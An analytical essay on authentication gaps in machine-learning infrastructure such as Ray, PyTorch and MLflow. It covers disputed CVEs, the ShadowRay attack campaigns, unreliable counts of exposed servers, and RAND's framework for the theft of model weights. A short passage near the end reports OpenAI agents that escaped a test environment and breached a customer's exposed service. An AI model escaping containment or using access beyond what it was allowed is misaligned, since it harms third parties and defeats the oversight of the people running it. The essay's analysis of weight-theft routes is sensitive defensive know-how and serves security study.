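People normally respond to a CVE by installing an update, but an update doesn't put a firewall around a cluster. In March 2024, Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, advised owners in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* to upgrade to the latest version of Ray. Upgrading would have fixed the four other flaws but not the missing authentication. An owner who followed the advice might reasonably have believed the problem was solved.

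Some evidence also supports Anyscale's worry about false reassurance. Keras's flawed "safe mode" reassured most of the people Digregorio and colleagues surveyed. A Ray password might likewise make users less careful about the network.

This argument works better against relying on a password than against having one. Firewalls can fail too, but that doesn't mean operators should go without one for fear of trusting it too much. Anyscale seems to have accepted this, since it now recommends turning on token authentication.

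### The researchers' case

Researchers reply that most people end up running the default configuration. Bishop Fox noted in 2023 that users had downloaded Ray's container image about five million times. Many downloads were probably automatic, but some users will have started Ray without reading its security page. Others may not know that a product they installed includes Ray. A warning in the manual will not reach everyone who needs to do the extra work of setting up the safe configuration.

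The evidence that people miss such warnings is fairly good. In the same survey, nearly half of the experienced users did not mention the danger of PyTorch's usual way of loading models, despite the warning in its manual. Attackers have also found many Ray clusters on the public internet, although Anyscale says they should never be there.

A missing authentication check can also make small mistakes elsewhere serious. In November 2025, Ray's developers fixed CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page send instructions to Ray through a developer's browser. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to put authentication on Ray's most sensitive functions. Ray had some protection against requests from browsers, but it was inadequate, and no password was required if it failed. Three months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) described another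 gap in the same protection, which let a web page delete jobs or shut down a service if the dashboard was reachable, again because those functions had no authentication by default.

These flaws weaken the claim that the operator alone is responsible for isolation. A developer who runs Ray on a laptop and never exposes it to the internet has followed the instructions reasonably well, but still browses the web on the same machine.

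### Do disputed flaws disappear from view?

Researchers at the Israeli company Oligo Security also argue that the "disputed" label itself leaves people exposed. In its March 2024 report on the attacks on Ray clusters that it named ShadowRay, Oligo called the missing authentication a "shadow vulnerability", meaning one that ordinary scans do not show but that can still lead to a break-in. According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Oligo reasoned that the flaw had no patch because it was under dispute, and that many development teams might not know about the risk. Anyscale answered that its customers were not affected and that none had reported related malicious activity. It also released tools for checking whether a cluster was open to the internet.

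These scans are mostly dependency scans, which list the packages a project uses and compare their names and versions with a database of known flaws. Whether a disputed flaw appears in the results depends on the database.

Some databases do include the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists it as critical, with a score of 9.8. That entry is part of the database GitLab's own scanner uses, so Oligo's claim is not true of every scanner, at least today.

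GitHub was much slower. It imported the entry in November 2023 but did not review it until 30 September 2025. GitHub sends developers automatic alerts only for advisories it has reviewed, so they would have received no alert from this one during the ShadowRay attacks. By comparison, GitHub reviewed the advisory on Ray's token setting within four days. The dispute may explain the 22-month delay, although GitHub leaves many old entries unreviewed for other reasons.

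Even a scanner that includes the flaw gives incomplete help. GitLab's entry covers versions up to 2.49.2 and lists no solution, although Bishop Fox and Anyscale both recommend an isolated network. GitHub's two advisories together stop at version 2.52.0. GitLab's February 2026 entry still described important functions as unauthenticated by default, so someone could upgrade past the listed versions, no longer see warnings, and run a cluster as open as before.

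Scanners of this kind can't check whether the network is isolated either, so they would show the same warning for an isolated cluster as for a public one. The maintainers could fairly say that the main effect of such a warning is that people learn to ignore warnings.

CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, and US federal agencies must deal with each one by a deadline. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the browser flaw on 17 August 2026 and gave agencies until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. RadicalNotion.AI's *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks CVE data, shows that this was the only one of Ray's seven CVEs on the list. The disputed flaw was not on it, although Oligo had reported more than two years earlier that attackers were using it.

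This may have less to do with the dispute than with the lack of an update. CISA generally adds a flaw only when there is a clear way to remedy it, and "install version 2.52.0" is a much clearer instruction than "redesign your network". But the lack of an update results from Anyscale's position. The evidence supports a weaker version of Oligo's argument. Some scanners still detected the flaw, but it received slower and less useful attention than an undisputed flaw of the same severity probably would have.

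### What the official rules say

The CVE Program rewrote its guidance on defaults in August 2026. Its rules still recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if they are poorly documented, surprising, or directly exploitable by an attacker. But the rules now allow a numbering authority to decide that a "consistently well-documented and widely-known" default is not a vulnerability.

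Ray fits both descriptions. An attacker can exploit its default directly, and the documentation states this plainly. It is more doubtful that the default is "widely known", given how many people have put Ray clusters on the internet. A numbering authority could defend either decision, and according to the rules, insecure defaults may attract more disputes than other cases.

Two other rules slightly favour the researchers. A numbering authority that cannot reach a clear decision should issue a number anyway, so that people have a way to discuss the problem. The rules also recommend agreeing with a supplier who says that a vulnerability exists, but make no such recommendation when the supplier says that none exists. MITRE relied on the vendor's security model when it ruled on Ray's tokens, but that was eight months before the new guidance, which does not apply to earlier decisions.

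Under the rules, what counts as a vulnerability can also change as attitudes shift. The program gives the example of sending data unencrypted, which was once normal. Open access from the internal network could also come to be considered a vulnerability if zero trust becomes the usual way to build a cluster.

Government guidance on secure defaults is less favorable to the maintainers. Since 2023, CISA and partner agencies in other countries have urged suppliers to make their products "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks as installed, with no extra setup or payment. The agencies would also prefer that suppliers replace the usual hardening guide, which explains how to make a product safer, with a "loosening guide", which explains the risks of turning protections off.

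Ray, PyTorch's distributed package and vLLM's traffic between nodes all fall short of this standard. But the guidance is voluntary, and it sets a goal for good design rather than defining a vulnerability. A product can have an unsafe design without malfunctioning. The agencies also wrote mainly for companies that sell finished products, while PyTorch is a free library that other developers build into their own systems.

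### A test based on the documentation

The vLLM and PyTorch cases suggest that software has a flaw if its default settings let it go outside the security boundary described in its documentation, even if the operator could have prevented an intrusion with a better firewall. If the software stays inside that boundary by default, an intrusion is the result of how someone deployed it.

| Case | Documented boundary | Does the software stay inside it? | What happened to the report |
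| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ray, no authentication (CVE-2023-48022) | The operator's isolated network | Yes | Disputed |
| Ray, tokens off by default (CVE-2025-34351) | The operator's isolated network, with tokens as an optional extra | Yes | Rejected |
| Ray, instructions through a browser (CVE-2025-62593) | The operator's isolated network | No, a web page could reach in from outside | Accepted and fixed |
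| PyTorch, RPC (CVE-2024-5480) | An internal network | Yes | Reportedly rejected |
| PyTorch, RemoteModule (CVE-2024-48063) | An internal network | Yes | Disputed |
| vLLM, KV cache transfers (CVE-2025-47277) | The private address chosen by the operator | No, it listened on every network | Accepted and fixed |

The test matches the outcome in all six cases, if a dispute counts as a partial win for the maintainers. The browser flaw is the most useful check. Like the flaw Anyscale refused to fix, it let a stranger run code on Ray, but Anyscale fixed this one, where the operator had not given the stranger access.

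But the test depends on when the developers wrote the documentation. PyTorch's policy for version 1.13.1 did not mention the distributed package, so a user of that version could not have learned the boundary from it. Anyscale added stronger warnings to Ray's documentation after Bishop Fox's report, though Ray's older security page already recommended a trusted network, which helps Anyscale's case. In general, a supplier should not be able to excuse a flaw by documenting it as intended behaviour afterwards.

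Sometimes a project's documents conflict. PyTorch's security policy says that its distributed features accept connections from anywhere, but its manual describes the address given to TCPStore as the one where the store should run. Most readers, evidently including vLLM's developers, would take this to mean that the store runs only there. TCPStore therefore behaves as the policy describes but arguably not as the manual does, and the CVE assigned to vLLM could have been assigned to PyTorch instead.

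Ray had no token authentication before version 2.52.0. Once Anyscale added it but left it off, VulnCheck could call that an insecure default and issue a new CVE. The catalogue's rules are stricter about bad settings than about missing features, so the improvement made Anyscale look worse. The documentation test avoids that result only by treating both versions of Ray as equally acceptable, even though the newer one lets careful operators block unauthorised users.

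A more basic problem is that suppliers choose the boundary themselves. A developer could pass the test by including no protection and saying so in the manual. The test can show whether software provides the protection its developer promised, but not whether that protection is good enough for a cluster that holds valuable model weights. That depends partly on how often operators keep these tools on the networks their developers intended.

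## What happened when these tools were exposed to the internet?

Many operators have put these tools on the public internet, and criminals have taken over a large number of them. The intruders mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole some credentials, and on some machines they could have copied AI models. No frontier laboratory is publicly known to have lost its weights this way.

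It is much harder to say how many servers were affected, because published figures mix up visible, unprotected and compromised servers. A server is visible if it answers an internet scan in a way that looks like Ray. It is unprotected if it would carry out a stranger's instructions, so a visible server may still be protected if its owner has put a login page in front of it. A server is compromised if there is evidence that an intruder has used it.

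### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

Oligo Security discovered the ShadowRay attacks by examining Ray clusters that were open to the internet. Ray's dashboard lists the jobs a cluster has run, so the intruders' commands were still visible alongside the owners' jobs.

Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers in the headline of its March 2024 report and hundreds of compromised clusters in the text. Both could be true, since a cluster has many servers. But Oligo gave no exact total, and it used the same round numbers for companies that were only open to attack.

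The oldest trace of an intruder dates from 5 September 2023, about a week after Bishop Fox privately reported Ray's missing authentication and 12 weeks before the CVE entry appeared. The entry's "disputed" label therefore can't have caused the earliest break-ins, though it may have helped later ones go unnoticed.

The clearest loss was computing power. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency-mining software or a hidden connection that let an intruder send commands. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool.

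Oligo estimated that the potentially compromised machines were worth almost a billion dollars. It cited a rental price of up to $858,480 a year for a single GPU machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not show that the attackers controlled that many top-priced machines, and one of its examples had cheaper workstation GPUs. The estimate also doesn't measure what the owners lost.

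It is less clear what data the attackers took. The job records showed them copying password hashes, which are scrambled versions of users' passwords. Oligo also found database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. An intruder could have read all of these, but Oligo mostly described what a thief could do with them rather than what anyone had done. The OpenAI tokens belonged to customers' accounts, so their exposure is not evidence of a break-in at OpenAI.

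The Hugging Face tokens may matter most for model safety, because some would have let a thief replace a company's models with altered ones, which other people might then download. Oligo also warned that intruders could steal models or tamper with them during training, but gave no example of either.

The victims included medical and video-analytics companies, elite educational institutions, and organisations in cryptocurrency and biopharma. Oligo did not name them.

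### The self-spreading attacks of 2025

Different attackers later used the same open design to build a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller. Lumelsky, Elbaz and their colleagues at Oligo found the campaign in early November 2025 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025), but it may have been running since September 2024. The attackers used captured clusters to find and take over other open clusters, so the botnet could grow largely by itself.

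The campaign was also hard to shut down. On 5 November, after a report from Oligo, GitLab removed the account the attackers were using to distribute their software. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked their new account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours.

The attackers again mainly wanted computing power. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines, shutting down each other's mining software and often the owners' jobs. On one cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, Ray's monitoring showed the GPUs as idle while an intruder was mining on them, so an owner who relied on the dashboard would not have noticed. The attackers also used the clusters they had taken over to flood websites with traffic.

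Lumelsky and Elbaz highlight one compromised cluster with more than a thousand active nodes, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent, or only about $3,000 per machine. At that price, these were probably ordinary servers, very different from the GPU machines developers use to train frontier models.

The evidence of stolen credentials is stronger than in the first campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers copied credentials giving full control of a working application's database, and that compromised machines held many cloud credentials and security tokens.

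Some of the machines held proprietary models, including weights saved as PyTorch files. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive containing several years of a company's source code, models and datasets. This is probably the closest either campaign came to a documented theft of weights, but Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that attackers could have stolen such files. They also say the archive expands to petabytes, which is almost certainly a mistake. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the files would have to shrink more than 4,000-fold, and model weights hardly compress at all.

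### Are 230,000 Ray servers exposed?

In the introduction to their report, Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, a figure that has been widely repeated. Later in the report, they write "over 200,000". Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so this is a count of visible servers. They had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, and did not say how many. They also acknowledged that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

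Their account of the growth is inconsistent too. The text compares 230,000 servers with "the few thousand" that Oligo saw during its first investigation, but a chart caption describes the rise to over 200,000 as tenfold, which would mean it started from about 20,000.

An independent count from the time of the first campaign was far lower. On 28 March 2024, Censys found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards, and 77% of those hosts had an exposed login page. Censys did not say whether the login pages protected Ray or another program on the same machine, so the number of unprotected dashboards may have been even lower.

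| Count of Ray servers | Visible | Unprotected | Compromised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oligo Security, March 2024 | Thousands | No separate count | "Hundreds" of clusters |
| Censys, March 2024 | 315 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 | Over 200,000 or over 230,000, including some honeypots | "A portion" | No total, only examples |

Censys's count of 315 hosts is easier to reconcile with Oligo's hundreds of clusters than with its thousands of servers, because one dashboard can serve many nodes. Neither Censys's count nor Oligo's earlier one is easy to reconcile with the figure of 230,000.

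Differences between search engines can't explain a gap of several hundredfold. In a paper about Censys's own system, Durumeric (2025) estimated that Censys finds 33% to 170% more live services than its competitors. Censys has an interest in that comparison, but even the highest estimate is less than a threefold difference, and it would make Censys's count the higher one.

Some of the increase is probably real, because many more organisations were using AI tools by late 2025. Honeypots could account for much of the rest. Censys's count of servers affected by a flaw in another product roughly doubled within a week, to about 41,800 hosts, because of a class of decoys that seemed designed to catch internet scanners.

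Counts of exposed servers can shrink when checked, as they did for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. According to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*, a secondhand summary, the security company Trend Micro found about 230,000 servers that seemed to host Ollama at some point in late 2025, but confirmed only about 113,000. In a separate test of some 5,200 Ollama servers, 31% answered a question without requiring authentication. Nobody has published equivalent checks for Ray, but if its figure shrank in the same way, tens of thousands of open servers would remain.

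The surest way to learn whether a Ray server is unprotected is to send it a job and see whether it runs, but this may be illegal without the owner's permission. Most counts are therefore based only on what is visible without sending a job.

### TorchServe and MLflow

Two earlier sets of flaws, in other machine-learning tools, led to similar warnings but much less evidence of harm.

In October 2023, Oligo Security published a chain of flaws in TorchServe, PyTorch's tool for serving models, and named it ShellTorch. Using a simple scanner, Oligo found tens of thousands of internet addresses that it considered completely exposed, many of them at Fortune 500 companies. It told SecurityWeek that an attacker who took over a TorchServe server could view, change, steal or delete the models on it. But The Register reported that none of the three companies involved had seen any sign of attackers using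 the flaws.

Some of TorchServe's weaknesses were oversights. Its default settings left its management controls open to outsiders, which Meta took steps to correct, and it included an outdated third-party library with a known flaw. But TorchServe was also designed to fetch models from other machines, and by default it did not limit which ones. Meta said an August update had fixed the issues. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* warned that the update did not resolve the unrestricted fetching, and told operators to restrict TorchServe to trusted sources themselves.

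MLflow records machine-learning experiments and stores the models they produce. In January 2024, Protect AI (2024) published a batch of flaws found through its huntr platform. The batch included four MLflow flaws with the maximum severity score of 10, all recorded within 50 days, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. An attacker could have used them to take over a system, read sensitive information or destroy data. Protect AI told the maintainers about the flaws 45 days before publication, SecurityWeek reported.

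These four flaws were oversights, since nobody intended MLflow to let a user overwrite arbitrary files on a server. But the decision to design MLflow without authentication by default made them much more serious. As Constantin explained in the trade magazine CSO in 2023, this default meant that anyone who could reach a server could exploit such flaws.

Fixing flaws one at a time had already proved unreliable. Protect AI disclosed an earlier MLflow flaw on 23 March 2023. According to Protect AI, a researcher found a way to bypass the first fix four days later, and someone reported a second bypass 23 days after that. Throughout this period, a password would have protected operators from strangers.

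Protect AI counted 867 publicly available MLflow servers when it announced that earlier flaw, and more than 1,000 within a couple of months. One of its engineers told Constantin that basically every organisation using MLflow was at risk of losing its AI models. That was too broad, because the danger was much smaller if strangers couldn't reach an organisation's server.

Attackers have since used a different MLflow flaw to steal credentials and other secrets, according to *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, August 2026).

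### Other attacks since 2025

By late 2025, Ray had become one routine target among several. Around 25 December, a criminal group called TeamPCP began attacking exposed Ray dashboards along with other common cloud services (The Hacker News, 2026). *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) lists the group's aims as stealing data, extorting money, locking files for ransom and mining cryptocurrency. The group also wanted machines from which to scan for further victims. An attacker could pursue these aims on almost any company's servers, and there is no sign that TeamPCP chose Ray to obtain models.

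AI agents have also begun to break into these tools. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that agents gained full control of a machine through a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. CISA has added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment ran code through a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to anyone on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). The customer was reportedly testing AI models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). Modal's own platform was not at fault.

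### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that attackers have taken over open Ray clusters. Oligo found the attackers' commands in the clusters' job records, and GitLab and GitHub both removed accounts that Oligo reported. A criminal group unconnected with the first campaign ran the second. Another company, Flare, described TeamPCP's attacks on Ray.

The evidence on scale is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from companies that sell security products or services, including Oligo, Protect AI, Censys and Flare. Oligo's 2025 report ends by showing how its software, which detects attacks on running programs, would have caught this one. Their findings may still be correct, and few others are investigating. But a security company has reason to lead with the largest number it can defend, and both of Oligo's reports open with a larger figure than the one they give later.

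All these studies are also observational. Researchers looked at servers that anyone on the internet could find, so they learned about the least careful operators. They cannot say what share of all Ray clusters is exposed, because a scan from outside can't detect the properly isolated ones. They also didn't follow a set of exposed servers over time to measure how many were compromised. The studies give good reason to conclude that leaving Ray open is dangerous, but not enough data to calculate the risk for a typical cluster.

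The attackers' behaviour only partly indicates the risk to frontier models. Some attackers could have copied proprietary models but mined cryptocurrency instead, perhaps because coins are easier to sell than an unknown company's model. A government that wanted a frontier model would have different priorities. It would also have good reason to avoid mining, which uses a lot of computing power and eventually attracts attention.

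Oligo's 2024 report cites Anyscale's claim that OpenAI, Amazon and Uber use Ray, but there is no indication that any of their clusters were open or compromised. Oligo didn't name the victims, so its reports can't rule out that one was a frontier laboratory. However, the organisations it describes are start-ups, universities and ordinary companies, and it would have had a strong commercial reason to mention a famous one. The well-known leaks of leading models came through people who had legitimate access.

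The lack of a publicly known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a laboratory that discovered a theft might not announce it. It is better evidence that frontier laboratories don't leave training clusters open to the whole internet, since criminals constantly scan for open clusters and would probably have found one.

A laboratory that keeps its clusters off the internet has avoided the mistake behind both ShadowRay campaigns, but it may still be open to the Ray browser flaw that CISA listed in August 2026. The flaw therefore matters more to a laboratory than any count of open servers. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers can use it against Ray clusters on a neighbouring network as well as the developer's own computer. The article does not identify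 any victims or their losses.

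## How much does such tooling add to the risk of weight theft?

Tools without authentication add most to the risk of theft when an intruder can reach them from anywhere on the internal network and the jobs they run can read the weights. If either condition fails, they add much less. Nobody has measured the difference. The closest evidence is the expert judgements that RAND collected for its 2024 report, which cover ways of stealing weights in general, not particular tools.

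### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors (methods that could help someone steal weights) in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

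The researchers listed a method if they found a real case of it working, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The experts then rated each method's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

A score is roughly the chance that a single operation succeeds, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to obtain them. Running code on a random company machine with no useful access does not count. Taking over a Ray cluster would count if it led towards the weights, but not if the cluster held only a student's experiments and gave no access to other systems.

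The scores are less precise than they look because they are rounded impressions of what the experts thought, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The scores are also for an average technology company with ordinary security. A frontier laboratory should be harder to steal from, though it also attracts more capable attackers.

### The methods that involve this tooling

Four of the 38 methods apply directly to tools built for trusted networks. The most obvious is exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and hardware. Besides the TorchServe and MLflow flaws, RAND cites a weakness made public in January 2024 that let a malicious program read private data, possibly including weights, from the memory of a GPU on the same machine. Because security is lax, attackers may need less skill to find these flaws than others, but they need to know more about machine learning.

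Another method is to exploit flaws that people have reported but suppliers have not completely fixed. Ray's missing authentication fits this description closely, since an operator can install every update and still have an open cluster. RAND warns that keeping software up to date is not enough to protect against such flaws.

If Anyscale is right that the design is sound, an open Ray cluster is instead a configuration mistake, which is also on RAND's list. In one of RAND's examples, attackers held nearly 23,000 databases to ransom because the owners had left them without a password. In another, Microsoft accidentally published 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords and keys, because an access token covered more files than intended. Calling the problem a configuration mistake rather than a vulnerability therefore changes its category on the list but does not make the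 weights any safer.

The last of the four is finding an extra copy that nobody guards as well as the main one. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only temporarily. The K2 Team usually kept one checkpoint for every 5,000 steps, which would leave about 90 from the main phase of training its largest model. The early ones are worth little, but a late one could be valuable. An open tool makes such copies easier to find, because an intruder's job can search the same shared storage as any other job.

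RAND mentions Ray by name, but lists it under deliberate tampering with the software that AI developers depend on. That is an odd category for it, because nobody had tampered with Ray and the attackers used it much as its developers intended.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to the theft of training methods and other know-how. The paper's experts thought every class of attacker could exploit configuration mistakes, including the weakest, which is roughly one person with limited security training, several days and up to $1,000. They attributed this mainly to defenders' failures rather than attackers' skill.

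That finding applies only partly to weights. Know-how can leak in a conversation or a few lines of code, while stealing weights requires copying a very large file. The experts also gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack was possible, but not necessarily that it would usually work.

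### Is AI infrastructure more vulnerable than other kinds?

RAND thinks machine-learning tooling is probably insecure, mainly because the field is young. The scarcity of known attacks therefore doesn't show that the tools are safe. Developers work fast and compromise on security, they rely on low-level software that nobody has audited, and researchers keep reporting serious flaws in the programs that control GPUs. RAND considers PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA (Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs) unlikely to be secure, because they depend on so much other software or are so flexible. It adds that even tools from a trusted, security-minded company can be insecure.

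The experts agreed that they were unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were. They differed much less about ordinary digital attacks, such as those using stolen passwords, unpatched software and bad configuration. The tools discussed here raise a problem of this ordinary kind, though in an unfamiliar setting, because they run code for anyone who connects. The experts' uncertainty about AI applies more to attacks such as reconstructing a model from its answers.

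Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the judgement two years later in almost the same words, and still described real-world examples as scarce. They added that research environments often put functionality and collaboration ahead of patching promptly. Two of the team also worked on the 2024 report, so their agreement with it is not really independent confirmation.

The judgement is also an inference from how the software is made, since neither report compares break-in rates for AI systems with those for anything else. The inference seems sound as far as the software goes, because the main training frameworks lack checks that an ordinary web service would have, and even Keras's "safe mode" turned out to be unsafe. But a training cluster, unlike a web service, doesn't have to be exposed to the internet, so weaker software need not mean more break-ins.

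### What a thief needs

A remote thief needs a position on the network, access to the weights, and a way to move them out before anyone notices and stops the theft. Few single methods provide all three, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign usually combines several.

An attacker normally has to get inside the trusted network before exploiting a missing authentication check, for instance by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by taking over a laptop. The exceptions are tools that operators have left open to the internet and flaws like the Ray browser flaw.

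The missing check adds most to the risk of weight theft when the tool's jobs can read the weights. Code that an intruder runs through the tool has the same privileges as the legitimate jobs, so it can read whatever they can. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help much if those jobs can decrypt them, as any job that uses the model must. If the jobs have no access to the weights, the intruder can run code on some useful machines but still has to find another way to reach the weights.

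The missing check does not help a thief move the weights out of the laboratory. The outside connection is slower than the links inside a cluster, and the laboratory may be monitoring it. K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes would take about an hour and 40 minutes to transfer over a steady one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND warns that a thief might settle for a copy compressed to four bits per weight, which would still perform decently. That would cut K2-Horizon to about 190 gigabytes and the transfer time to 25 minutes. A laboratory that caps outgoing data can slow or stop the transfer even if every internal tool is unsecured.

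The missing check lets a thief skip one stage of the work, and how much that helps depends on how hard the laboratory has made that stage.

### One laboratory, arranged two ways

A hypothetical laboratory has 3,000 devices on its internal network, 300 of which belong to people who use the computing cluster. It runs Ray for experiments, with token authentication switched off, and has a nearly finished frontier model.

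Suppose first that the laboratory has a flat network, meaning one without internal barriers. Every device can reach Ray, and every job can read the shared storage that holds the model's checkpoints. An intruder who takes over a laptop in the sales department can submit a job that reads the weights, without stealing a researcher's password or finding a flaw in Ray.

Turning on token authentication would help, but perhaps less than one would expect. It would keep out an intruder on the sales laptop, who would now need one of the 300 devices that hold a token. If intruders land on devices at random, they would be ten times less likely to land on a useful one. But a skilled attacker would target a researcher from the start, and the researcher's token would open the same storage. Only authorization can limit what the attacker could reach with that researcher's account.

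Now suppose the laboratory moves the weights to a separate segment, a part of the network with its own guarded boundary. Researchers outside the segment use the model through a permitted interface, a program that lets them work with the weights but restricts copying. For example, RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output, and a somewhat less restricted one for trusted researchers who need to train the model further.

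Ray is still running and still open outside the segment. The intruder on the sales laptop can take it over just as easily, but gains much less.

| What the intruder can do through Ray | Flat network | Weights on a separate segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the research machines | Yes | Yes |
| Read experimental code, data and small models | Yes | Yes |
| Read the frontier model's weights | Yes | No, unless someone has left a copy outside the segment |
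| Send requests to the frontier model | Yes, by running a copy | Perhaps, by posing as a researcher |
| Interfere with the frontier model's training | Yes | No, unless the intruder also gets into the segment |
| Move the weights out of the laboratory | Only with a way past the outer defences | Only after getting into the segment as well |

The intruder would still do real damage in the second case. Research machines often hold passwords for other systems, and one of those passwords might open the protected segment. The interface also has to be very restrictive. RAND notes that a function returning just one weight at a time would expose the whole model, because someone could call it repeatedly.

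A more basic difficulty is that the frontier model's training job needs the full weights, so it has to run inside the protected segment, where PyTorch's processes still accept connections without checking who is making them. The laboratory has shrunk the trusted network from 3,000 devices to the machines that the training run needs, but hasn't eliminated it. The fewer people and programs can reach those machines, the less the missing checks matter.

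The separation also hinders researchers. RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working give people full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally. These would not work through a permitted interface. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access had to fall as low as a few dozen, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A laboratory that grants an exception to every team with a good reason will end up close to a flat network again.

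### Has an intruder on the network already won?

One argument against securing these tools is that anyone capable of breaking into a frontier laboratory will reach the weights whatever the tools inside are like. They will collect passwords, take over an administrator's account and use the same access as the staff. On this view, money spent on authentication inside the cluster would be better spent on keeping intruders out of the network.

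Some of RAND's examples support this. Hackers who attacked the Sands casino company started with a poorly protected test server, stole a senior engineer's credentials and used them to compromise the rest of the network. Thieves got into the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation contractor, then moved on to the systems that held customers' data. A few of the experts went further and said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

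But these intruders still had to do more once they were inside. At Sands they needed the engineer's credentials, and better protection for those credentials might have stopped them or at least given someone time to notice. On the flat network in the example above, an intruder can read the weights without any further step. The claim that an intruder inside the network has already won is true there because of how the laboratory arranged its network, so it is hardly a reason to leave the network that way.

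RAND recommends that laboratories facing serious attackers assume that some attackers already have access they shouldn't. An attacker might be an employee, might know of a flaw that nobody else has found, or might have studied the system for longer than its developers. The laboratory should therefore have several independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they count the whole system as failed.

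A zero-day is a flaw that the software's supplier and the wider security community don't yet know about, so no fix exists. RAND argues that stopping an attacker who has two zero-days is a very different problem from stopping one who has 50. If an attacker must use at least one zero-day to get through each layer of security, most criminals will run out after a few layers. RAND therefore recommends two independent layers against criminal groups and insiders, four against the standard operations of leading states, and eight against their top-priority operations. An attacker doesn't need a zero-day to get through a tool that runs anyone's code, so a laboratory can't count that tool as a layer.

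This is persuasive for criminals and many state-backed groups, but much less certain for the strongest attackers. The evidence consists of expert opinion and past break-ins, and the experts disagreed most about those attackers. Some thought the measures recommended against criminals and insiders would be enough to stop everyone. Extra layers are also meant to give a laboratory more time to spot an intruder, but that helps little if the laboratory isn't watching closely, and according to RAND, most state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

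The benefit of fixing the tools also depends on what other weaknesses remain. RAND stresses that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server, a thief can take that copy even if Ray has a password.

### What AI has changed

AI tools drove a surge in newly discovered software flaws in 2026. Attackers are also using AI to exploit such flaws, as in the attack on MONAI Label. This makes it easier for them to gain initial access to a laboratory's network.

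RAND reported in 2024 that a single zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. On the scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use, a lone professional hacker would spend at most $10,000 on an entire operation, so even the cheapest zero-day would have used up the budget. If AI can find one for a fraction of the price, such hackers can attempt break-ins that they previously couldn't afford. Both sets of expert judgements predate the surge (the later workshop took place in May 2025), so they may well underestimate the weaker attackers.

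Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and it isn't obvious whether they or attackers gain more overall. But using AI to find flaws makes little difference to a design that leaves out authentication. An attacker can learn from the manual, without AI, that Ray runs whatever people send it, and defenders won't fix a behaviour that the maintainers consider correct. If suppliers repair ordinary flaws faster, missing authentication checks will probably make up a larger share of the weaknesses that remain.

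The same trend makes barriers inside the network more valuable, since more intruders are likely to get that far, but also less reliable, because AI can look for mistakes in a password check as easily as in any other software. This is another reason to have several layers, and to keep the programs that protect the weights small enough for people to check thoroughly.

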